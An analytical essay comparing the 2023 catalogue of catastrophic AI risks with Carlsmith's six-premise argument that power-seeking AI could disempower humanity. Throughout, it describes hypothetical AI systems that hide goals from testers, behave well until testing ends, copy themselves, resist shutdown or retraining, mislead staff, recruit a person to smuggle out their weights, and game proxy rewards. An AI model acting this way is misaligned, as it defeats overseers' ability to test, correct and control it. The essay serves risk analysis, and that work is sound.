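# The four sources of catastrophic AI risk (2023) set against the six premises of the power-seeking argument

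## The four sources of risk and the six premises

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, could do harm on the scale of a great war or a pandemic, or even end humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the risks by cause into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead follows a single route to disaster in six premises, so that readers can find the step they doubt. The argument ends with AI systems permanently taking power from humanity by 2070, and Carlsmith estimates the probability of that outcome.

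The two works overlap only in part. The catalogue includes both a plague that terrorists engineer with the help of AI and an AI system that deceives its operators to gain power, but the six premises are only about the second kind of event. Each danger in the catalogue may make one of the premises more probable, lead to catastrophe even if the premises are false, or do both. The probability in the power-seeking report leaves out catastrophes that don't depend on the premises, so it is not an estimate of AI risk in general.

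### A catalogue by cause

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside wrote the 2023 overview at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They write mostly for empirical AI researchers, but they meant this paper for everyone, so they simplified the style and included many pictures and invented stories. They thought that accessible information on how an AI catastrophe might happen was scarce, and scattered across papers that were for narrow audiences or on single risks.

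Hendrycks and colleagues borrow their method from risk management. They ask what could go wrong before it does, so their overview is a list of possibilities, not a forecast. They grant that some of the catastrophes are more likely than others, that some exclude each other, and that the AI systems of 2023 were not yet advanced enough to contribute to all of them. Their executive summary gives no probability for any of them. They sort the risks by cause into four sources, each with several specific hazards.

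*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the cause of malicious use as intentional. Its opening example is the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, aiming to bring about the end of the world. The hazards are AI-assisted bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, the use of persuasive AI for propaganda, and censorship and mass surveillance that could concentrate power irreversibly. Bioterrorism gets the most concrete treatment. The paper cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to make new pathogens, and notes that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months. It argues that an AI assistant could increase the number of capable people by orders of magnitude, and the risk along with it. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design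 system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

A candidate molecule is some way from a weapon, though, and the claim that risk rises in proportion to the number of people who could make one rests on an assumption about how many of them would want to. The paper's better argument may be that when many people hold a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe, and that person need not be a terrorist. A research team could publish a biological model in good faith, and it would then be public even if every other team had judged that it should be withheld.

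The AI race is an environmental or structural cause of risk, so harm can occur without anyone intending it. Competition pushes nations and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control, although doing so is in no one's interest. The military hazards are autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated warfare, in which an accident can escalate before any human has time to step in. On the commercial side, companies replace human labour and put profits ahead of safety, which could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems. If AI systems compete with one another over a long period, selection may also favour selfish traits among them, and their advantages over humans could allow them to displace humanity.

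Organizational risks have an accidental cause. The precedents are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. The worry is that AI developers are just as fallible and understand their technology less well. A laboratory could leak a model by mistake or lose it to thieves. It could neglect safety research, improve its systems' general capabilities faster than their safety, or silence employees who raise concerns. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" attributes all of these dangers to a weak safety culture.

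The last source, rogue AIs, is an internal risk, arising from the systems themselves and from the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than its makers. Hendrycks and colleagues list proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a flawed measure of what people want to an extreme; goal drift, in which its goals change as it adapts to new surroundings; power-seeking, which might be a rational means to the system's goals; and deception, in which it appears to be under control when it is not. They describe these problems as more technical than those of the other sources, and they give their own short version of the power-seeking argument when discussing them.

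The boundaries between the four sources are loose in places. Stealing a model is intentional, yet the theft is listed under accidents, presumably because the laboratory's poor security allows it. Deliberately releasing an uncontrolled agent is listed under malicious use, though the agent, once released, is a rogue AI like any other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has a section on connections between the risks, and notes that severe misuse could destabilise society and make the other risks more likely. The loose boundaries don't matter to a reader who wants to know where to intervene, but they make a hazard's heading a poor guide to how the resulting catastrophe would come about.

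### An argument in six premises

Joseph Carlsmith is a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate. According to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research organisation Forethought, he was a senior advisor at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude. He wrote the power-seeking report as part of a project at Open Philanthropy to write down and test the beliefs behind its spending. In his farewell essay of November 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalled that the team had in mind a thoughtful reader who did not trust the organisation's staff or advisors, but who should still be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or show where it failed. In the forum post that released the text, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*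 (2021), he described his conclusions as rough and unstable personal views, not the institution's. He later condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an essay collection from Oxford University Press.

That intended reader explains the form. An argument in numbered premises, each with a probability, lets a sceptic point to the number that looks wrong. The premises, close to his wording, concern what will happen by 2070:

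1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (the term is explained below).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that stay free of unintended power-seeking on every input they would meet if deployed than to build APS systems that would engage in it and yet look at least superficially attractive to deploy. The power-seeking in question arises from problems with the systems' objectives.
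4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. As a measure of "high-impact" he suggests that they collectively cause more than 1 trillion dollars of damage, in 2021 dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

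Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones being true. Judging premise 5 therefore means assuming that AI systems seeking power have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and asking how likely humanity is then to lose control altogether. The earlier premises cover how likely that damage is.

"APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Carlsmith defines a system's capability as advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, political or military strategy. Agentic planning means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The system is strategically aware if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow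 from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. A strategically aware planner could predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a person could, and would use that knowledge when it plans.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves in order to win, so it is an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it uses plans to choose its own outputs in pursuit of an objective. A group of systems can qualify together even when no member does. Carlsmith imagines four programs that are collectively trying to run a company, though none of them is trying to do so individually: one proposes strategies, another predicts earnings, a third predicts whether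 a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the work.

Carlsmith set the bar for APS systems low on purpose. An APS system does not have to match humans at everything, and some APS systems might pose no great threat even in large numbers. He was looking for properties that a dangerous system must have, and he doubted that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. As a result, premise 1 is comparatively easy to satisfy, and the argument depends more on the later premises.

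Premise 2 uses "incentives" more broadly than usual. If people pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, Carlsmith counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. The premise can therefore be true even if nobody specifically wants strategically aware planners. They might be the cheapest way to get the work done, or any sufficiently sophisticated system might become one without anyone intending it.

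Premises 3 and 4 both depend on deployment. A laboratory may train a system that would seize power if it could, but the system does not make premise 4 true as long as it stays out of use. Premise 3 compares safe systems with unsafe ones that someone would still be tempted to deploy. The temptation could arise because the system hides its faults, because its makers overrate their control over it, or because they know the danger and go ahead under competitive pressure. Carlsmith mentions "unintentional deployment" as one way a catastrophe could occur outside his premises, since a system that gets out by mistake need not have been attractive to anyone.

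### Misaligned behaviour, power and unintended power-seeking

The power-seeking argument covers only one kind of AI failure. Carlsmith first defines unintended behaviour as behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference between unintended and misaligned behaviour with an AI system whose designers want it to make money on the stock market. It buys a share because it expects the price to rise, but the price falls and it loses money. The designers did not intend this, but the behaviour was not misaligned, because the system was trying to do what they wanted and acted on a false belief. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, not one giving a bad presentation, and to a heat-seeking missile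 locked on the wrong target, not a nuclear plant melting down. He admits he has no rigorous way to attribute a failure to a system's objectives rather than to something else, and expects the line to be hard to draw in some cases.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly anything that, in a particular setting, would be useful to many kinds of agents with many different aims. Examples include money, computing power, energy, infrastructure, social influence and not being switched off. Unintended power-seeking is a kind of misaligned behaviour in which an AI system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith lists many forms it could take, including hacking, making backup copies, lying to people about goals, resisting retraining or shutdown, and taking control of factories or laboratories.

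Misalignment does not always involve power-seeking. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity to only one of them during certain storms. That behaviour is misaligned and may do serious harm. But if the system does not try to acquire more computers for the job or stop engineers from removing it, it is not seeking power, and someone can correct the fault. Carlsmith links misalignment to power-seeking through a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. It holds that, by default, an APS system that plans strategically for a problematic objective will also tend to seek power on some inputs, because power is useful for almost any objective. He treats this as an empirical claim. Training might produce systems with faulty objectives that never consider plans for gaining power, which would be very good news, and he says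 this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Premise 3 is about whether a system is free of unintended power-seeking on the inputs it will in fact receive. Carlsmith calls this property practical alignment with respect to power-seeking. It is weaker than being free of such behavior on every input that physics allows, and it depends on the system's circumstances as well as the system itself. A system with dangerous tendencies can have it if people limit the system's abilities and keep it away from situations that would bring those tendencies out.

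The standard is what the designers intend, whether or not their intentions are good. An AI weapon that kills exactly the people its makers want dead is behaving as intended. Carlsmith says explicitly that designers' intentions may be bad, and he leaves the wider problem of making AI go well largely outside his report. If designers think their system is quite likely to seek power, do not want it to, and deploy it anyway, he counts the result as unintended, even if they foresaw it. He concedes that this choice is not especially principled. It matters a great deal for the catalogue's second heading, which is mainly about people who see the danger and keep racing.

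### The credences and their product

In section 8 of the report, Carlsmith assigned each premise a credence (a subjective probability) conditional on the premises before it, so multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six premises are true. The right-hand column below shows the running product.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
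| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power, with over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is his "~5%". His intermediate figures from 2021 also imply a chance of more than one in eight that power-seeking AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage by this route, though he thought the world would more likely than not recover.

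Some of these probabilities have much more reasoning behind them than others. The report does not argue for its 65 percent on premise 1, which draws on other investigations at Open Philanthropy, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 above 65 percent. The 20 percent chance that premise 2 fails is mostly the chance that collections of specialised programs will do the work without any strategic planner. He was least sure what to think about premise 3. He expected a system that is safe under all conditions to be very hard to build, but was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that is safe in the conditions it will actually face. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many faults unless the system successfully deceived its testers.

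He doubted premise 4 because smaller failures would give warnings, the systems' abilities and time horizons might be limited, and everyone has strong motives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He still put it at 65 percent because the world has many actors, some less cautious than others, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. He doubted premise 5 because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human control. He admitted that he hadn't thought very much about premise 6.

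Carlsmith asked readers to hold all of this "very lightly". When he put low and high estimates into every premise, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what was on his mind. A long chain of premises can also make the answer artificially low, since people hesitate to assign very high probabilities and the underestimates multiply. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again arrived at about 5 percent. He said this was only weak reassurance, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

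In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10 percent. The note gives no new credences for the individual premises, so anyone who works premise by premise has to use the old ones, which no longer multiply to his overall estimate.

Carlsmith explained the change in an essay of May 2023, writing that he had realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5 percent was too low. He had put 65 percent on the systems becoming possible, so a total of 5 percent implied that, once they were possible, he would be about 92 percent confident of coming through safely. He did not expect to feel nearly that confident when facing machines that surpass humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled the figure. He wrote that new evidence might have justified the increase, but that perhaps he had simply been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops".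 On that account, the revision at least partly corrected a number that had never fitted his other beliefs, and was only partly, if at all, a response to new evidence about AI.

Carlsmith's latest published estimate, in his farewell essay of November 2025, is a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. This estimate is broader than the report's because it has no end date, while the report's stops at 2070, and it is not restricted to unintended power-seeking. It confirms that his level of concern has stayed well above 5 percent but gives little indication of which premise he would now change.

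### Catastrophic and existential

The two works also differ in how severe an outcome must be to count. Hendrycks and colleagues call an event catastrophic if it has devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and existential if humanity could never recover from it. Their clearest example of an existential catastrophe is extinction, and another is a permanent dystopia. Their overview covers both kinds of event, and many of the hazards it describes could be catastrophic without being existential. For example, a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic, but humanity would recover from it.

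The six premises lead only to the second grade of catastrophe, the existential kind. Carlsmith takes his definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith takes this to mean an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is far below that level. He cites estimates of about 770 billion dollars for Chernobyl and about 16 trillion for the damage Covid-19 did in the United States alone. The first four premises could therefore all be true of a disaster smaller than the pandemic.

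Premise 6 is needed because someone could accept that AI systems will take over and still expect the systems to build a good future, perhaps because they believe that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to value the same things. Carlsmith finds that unlikely, so he gives premise 6 a probability of 95 percent. He does not assume that humans must keep power forever. People might one day rightly choose to share it with AI systems, but he is concerned about systems that leave them no choice.

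Carlsmith's argument covers one version of the worry about AI, and he says there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI", including other ways it could cause existential catastrophe. Even for power-seeking before 2070, he regards the product of the six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because a system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power, or someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A reader who commented on the draft had noticed how easy it is to confuse the probability that all six premises are true with the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by any path.

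Even that small addition leaves out two groups of scenarios. In one, AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways"; in the other, misalignment leads to existential catastrophe without any power-seeking. He sets the second group aside because an AI system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why they would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale. He gives no comparable reason for leaving out the first group. He claims that power-seeking is the most salient route to existential catastrophe from *unintended* AI behaviour, which leaves open how it compares with the harm people might deliberately do to one another using AI systems that work as intended.

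## When a premise covers a hazard

Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs are causes of catastrophe. The six premises are claims about what will happen by 2070, and Carlsmith can give each one a probability because it will turn out to be true or false. A cause can't be true or false, so none of the four sources can be the same thing as a premise, even when both deal with the same events, as rogue AIs and premise 4 do.

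A cause can still affect how probable a claim is. Competition between laboratories, a careless safety team, or a flaw in a training method might each make premise 4 more probable. Several sources can affect the same premise, and any of them may affect other premises too. A hazard can matter because it affects a premise or because it leads to catastrophe by some other path.

### Two questions

Hendrycks and colleagues give no rule for telling these two ways apart, and neither does Carlsmith. The test below comes from neither work. It consists of two questions about each hazard:

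1. Does the hazard change the probability of any premise?
2. Could the hazard still cause a catastrophe if no AI system ever sought power in unintended ways?

| Changes a premise? | Catastrophe possible without unintended power-seeking? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Absorbed hazard |
| Yes | Yes | Split hazard |
| No | Yes | Hazard without counterpart |
| No | No | No path to catastrophe |

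Premise 4 covers the hazard of a system that hides its goals from its testers. Such a system makes the premise more probable, and because Carlsmith counts lying to people about goals as a form of power-seeking, the hazard would not exist in a world without unintended power-seeking. A careful estimate of premise 4 already includes such systems, so adding them to the total as a separate risk would count them twice.

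Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a danger that probably has no counterpart among the premises. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state track its rivals' missiles and submarines that used to be safe, those rivals may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The AI systems would be working as intended, and the fighting need not involve AI. Better tracking doesn't make APS systems cheaper to build or harder to align.

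The second question is about a world without unintended power-seeking but otherwise unchanged. That world still has terrorists, generals and companies that rush, so plenty of danger may remain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) would pose catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the misuse risk. Such a technique could make premise 4 less probable but catastrophic misuse more probable, and someone who asked only the first question would overlook the added risk.

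For the first question, only increases in a premise's probability count, and only if they come before the catastrophe. Without this restriction, every hazard would have a counterpart, because any big enough disaster changes the probability of premise 1. A plague that killed most of the world's engineers, for example, would make APS systems by 2070 less likely.

A hazard that gets "no" twice can cause harm only through power-seeking and does not make power-seeking more likely, so it is not a path to catastrophe. Strictly, this holds only if the premises cover all unintended power-seeking, and they leave out systems that don't meet the APS definition. A model that escapes from its laboratory can still count towards premise 4, because Carlsmith calls such an escape "unintentional deployment".

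### A developer halves its testing

Suppose a company has built an APS system that plans and runs biological research. The company meant to test it for six months, but a rival is about to release something similar, so the company stops testing after three months and puts the system to work.

The answer to the first question is yes, because of premise 4. Carlsmith argues that people may deploy a power-seeking system partly because they don't know it will seek power. Their beliefs depend on how much effort they have put into gathering evidence, how good their tests are, and how closely the tests resemble the conditions of use. With half the effort, the company is more likely to believe wrongly that the agent is safe. Premise 3 hardly changes, since a safe agent is as hard to build as before.

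The effect on premise 4 depends on the agent. If the agent can recognise a test and behaves well until it ends, three more months of the same tests might have found nothing. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously because deployment would give such a system more influence to use in pursuing its objectives. But if the fault appears only on unusual inputs and the agent doesn't hide it, the lost months of testing matter much more.

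The second question turns on what the agent does once it is at work. Here are four possibilities:

- Its objective is faulty, and it copies itself to other computers and misleads the staff who try to stop it.
- Its objective is faulty in another way. It cares only about the speed of results, so it skips containment steps, but it does not resist being switched off.
- Its objective is what the company wanted, but it designs a dangerous organism without knowing that the organism is dangerous.
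- It works well, and it helps a user who asks for a deadly pathogen.

Only the first agent seeks power, and it makes premise 4 true if the damage is large enough. The second is passively misaligned, like Carlsmith's electrical grid. People could correct it, but switching it off would not recover an organism that had already escaped the building. The third resembles his share-trading system, which failed because of a false belief. In the fourth case, only the humans are malicious. Any of the last three could in principle kill a great many people without unintended power-seeking, so the answer to the second question is also yes, and the shortened test is a split hazard.

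Small changes to the story give other results. If the company drops only its tests for power-seeking, the hazard is absorbed, because those tests would be pointless in a world where no system sought power. If the product predicts the shapes of proteins and plans nothing, no premise changes, but a malicious user could still do harm with it, so the hazard is without counterpart. If the product recommends films, both answers are presumably no. Where "less testing" belongs in the scheme depends on which tests the company dropped and what the system can do.

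### How two other schemes sort the example

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It sorts risks by who has bad intent and by what the AI system knew. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is a short series of outputs that causes harm the system did not foresee. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

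This division is meant to group dangers that respond to similar safeguards. For example, restricting access helps against malicious users, and better oversight during training helps against misaligned systems. Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and do not assign them probabilities.

Shah and colleagues would put the first two agents together under misalignment, because their definition does not require the system to seek power and even includes a program that unfairly rejects loan applications from minority groups. They would class the third agent's error as a mistake, like that of their example agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. But they use "know" very broadly. A system counts as knowing something if engineers could find the relevant information in its internal activity,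 even if the system could not put it into words. If the third agent had such information about the organism, its error would move from mistakes to misalignment, but it would not fall under premise 4 in either case.

The decision to shorten the test does not clearly fit any of the four areas, which classify the harm rather than the choice that allowed it. The harm would be structural only if one party acting differently would have made no difference. The company could have kept the test at six months, so the harm is not structural unless its rivals would have released equally unsafe agents anyway.

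Zwetsloot and Dafoe would pay much more attention to that decision. They object to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse alone, because this directs attention to the last step before the harm. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

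The company with the shortened test is in a similar position. If risks are divided into accidents and misuse, the first three agents cause accidents and the fourth is a case of misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would add that competition helped cause all four cases.

| What the agent does | Covered by premise 4? | Shah and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks power because of a faulty objective | Yes, if the damage is large enough | Misalignment | Accident with structural causes |
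| Skips containment steps but seeks no power | No | Misalignment | Accident with structural causes |
| Designs a dangerous organism unknowingly | No | Mistake | Accident with structural causes |
| Helps a user make a pathogen | No | Misuse | Misuse with structural causes |

The last column has double labels because structure is more a way of looking at a risk than a separate group of risks. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* similarly argues that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

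People also disagree about what an accident is. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind plan, replies that when someone deploys a product, "accident" seems to him to imply blame, as people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong. The company that halved its testing was surely negligent, but which label it gets depends on how one understands blame. The two questions can be answered without settling that dispute, though the answers still depend on what the designers intended the agent to do.

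### Hadshar's translation of the premises

Rose Hadshar has already restated the power-seeking argument in another framework's terms. She reviewed the evidence for the argument at the research group AI Impacts in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which has an appendix with a table of Carlsmith's premises beside the claims she used in their place. She says her claims are closely related to the premises but not identical to them.

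Hadshar splits premise 1 into separate claims about capability, goal-directedness and situational awareness, and replaces "by 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future". Premise 2 has no equivalent. Premise 3 becomes the claim that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, and Hadshar gives two ways this could happen. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from what they meant. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it after deployment. Premise 4 becomes the claim that some of these systems will seek power, and no longer mentions a trillion dollars of damage. Premises 5 and 6 are nearly unchanged.

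Some of the changes are bigger than they look. Situational awareness means that a system knows it is an AI system and can tell whether it is in training or in use. Strategic awareness, the property in premise 1, means understanding what would follow from gaining power over people. A system could plausibly have situational awareness without much strategic awareness. Premise 3 is a comparison of difficulty, whereas Hadshar claims only that misaligned systems will exist.

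These changes do little harm in a review of whether AI systems develop bad goals and seek power. They would do more harm here, because human decisions enter the argument in premises 2 to 4. For example, the decision of the company with the shortened test matters to premise 4 because that premise is about deployed systems, but Hadshar's claim about power-seeking doesn't mention deployment. If we used her claims, more of the catalogue's hazards would seem to have no counterpart in the argument. The answer to the first question depends on the wording of the premises, which is a good reason to keep the original wording.

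Hadshar also makes a small part of the comparison with the catalogue in her footnotes, where she relates specification gaming to what Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming, and goal misgeneralization to what they call goal drift.

### Catastrophes with several causes

Someone might object that the second question is too strict, because real accidents rarely have a single cause. A disabled brake, worried engineers and a business unit under threat all contributed to the Uber crash. The causes of an AI catastrophe would probably be at least as mixed, including haste, malice and power-seeking, so imagining it without one of them may seem artificial.

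But the question still works when a catastrophe has several causes, because it is about whether catastrophe would still be possible if one of them were removed. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment. The plot wouldn't exist without the system's power-seeking, so this path to catastrophe depends on the premises even though it also needs a human accomplice.

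A related difficulty, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is that changing one party's behaviour often leaves the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. This is a good reason to distrust questions about a single company. But the second question is about removing unintended power-seeking from every AI system at once, so no other system could take the place of the one that was stopped.

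The objection is stronger when power-seeking makes a disaster worse but isn't needed to cause it. Suppose automated weapons start a war that kills millions, and power-seeking systems then use the chaos to take permanent control. The war would be a catastrophe even without the takeover, but perhaps not an existential one. Whether a premise covers the hazard then depends on whether the question is about catastrophes in general or only existential ones, and it is best to answer for both.

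I would worry more that the question is too lenient.

Almost any hazard "could" kill millions without power-seeking given enough bad luck, so answering "yes" on mere possibility would split nearly every hazard. A "yes" needs a concrete sequence of events and some idea of how likely it is. For the research agent, the best reason to say yes may be the user who wants a pathogen. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse, although they name research into new technologies as one of the two settings where a mistake is most likely to cause it.

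## Rogue AIs and the premises they restate

Of the four sources, rogue AIs come closest to the six premises, and the likeness is no coincidence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their discussion of power-seeking "draws heavily" on Carlsmith. They cite his condensed essay for Oxford University Press, not the long report of 2021, and they finish with a short argument of their own, whose premises they call plausible but not certain:

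1. There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look attractive to deploy, partly because of competitive pressure.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

If all this is true, they conclude, power-seeking AI systems "could lead to human disempowerment, which would be a catastrophe".

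### Three premises beside six

| Carlsmith, by 2070 | Hendrycks and colleagues, no date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | Not stated | The argument takes powerful agents for granted |
| 2. Strong incentives to build and deploy them | Strong incentives to build powerful agents | Strategic awareness drops out |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | Perfectly controlled agents are likely harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may be attractive | "Much harder" becomes "likely harder", and competition enters the premise |
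| 4. Deployed systems seek power, with over 1 trillion dollars of damage | Some agents deliberately seek power over humans | No minimum damage |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | Power-seeking "could" lead to disempowerment | "Will" becomes "could", and permanence drops out |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Disempowerment would be a catastrophe | "Existential" drops out |

The argument still works without a date. Carlsmith wrote that his main arguments don't depend on the systems arriving in any particular period. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. But without a date, there is no year after which anyone can say the short argument was wrong, and nobody can compare its conclusion with his 5 percent estimate.

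The claim about control is weaker than premise 3 and more likely to be true. Almost any technology is easier to build than to build safely, as Carlsmith notes of planes and email clients. Perfect control is also a higher standard than the one in premise 3, which requires only safety on the inputs a system will actually receive. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid Carlsmith's doubts about that premise, but an agent can be imperfectly controlled and still never try to gain power over anyone. Their argument therefore relies on the claim about power to establish much of what premise 3 establishes in the longer argument.

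It could also come true through a minor incident, because it sets no minimum level of damage. Carlsmith imagines a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Whether that system was seeking power "over humans" is debatable. An agent that lied to its supervisors to keep running probably would count, even if they caught it within the hour, but the damage would fall far short of what premise 4 requires.

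The risk estimate falls most at premise 5. On the 2021 figures, more than half of the risk left after premise 4 disappears there, because humanity might still regain control. Carlsmith writes that a system seeking more power would need computers, money and secrecy, and would face defenders with their own AI systems. After serious incidents, governments might also ban whole classes of product, much as countries have so far avoided human cloning.

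Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of this in an appendix of questions and answers, where they explain why people might be unable to switch a dangerous system off. The catastrophe may move too fast, society may depend on the system, and its users may fight to keep it running, as people have done with Bitcoin and illegal websites. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini add that software is easy to copy, so capable systems could become numerous enough to gain power by cooperating, even if none of them was much cleverer than a person. These are good reasons to think disempowerment possible, which is all that "could" requires, but they don't show that Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5 is too low.

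The same appendix contains a defence of premise 6. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the hope that more intelligent systems would also be more moral needs three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths would be good for humans if AI systems acted on them, and that AI systems would act on them. A system devoted to the wellbeing of all life might decide that humans need too many resources and replace them with AI systems that could be happy with fewer. Carlsmith gives the simpler example of a program built to lose at chess, which won't come to believe it should win as it becomes more intelligent.

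Bales and colleagues report an objection from Müller and Cannon, who think a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and look for ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history were intelligent enough to threaten large parts of humanity but never examined themselves in this way.

The catalogue lists competitive pressure under its own heading, the AI race, but the power-seeking argument also includes it as a reason why people deploy agents they can't fully control. An estimate of the risk from rogue AIs based on this argument therefore already includes part of the risk from the AI race. Adding a separate figure for races that end with power-seeking systems would count that part twice.

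### Proxy gaming

Hendrycks and colleagues describe four ways an AI system could go rogue: proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. The six-premise argument directly covers only power-seeking.

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on something measurable that usually accompanies that goal. In proxy gaming, the system finds ways to score well on the measure without achieving the goal. The oldest example in the overview is from 1902, when French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for rat tails, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, perhaps to keep up the supply. Similarly, an AI agent that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game circled the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Hospital software that used past healthcare costs as a measure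 of medical need underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had spent less on them. As a result, it selected fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have.

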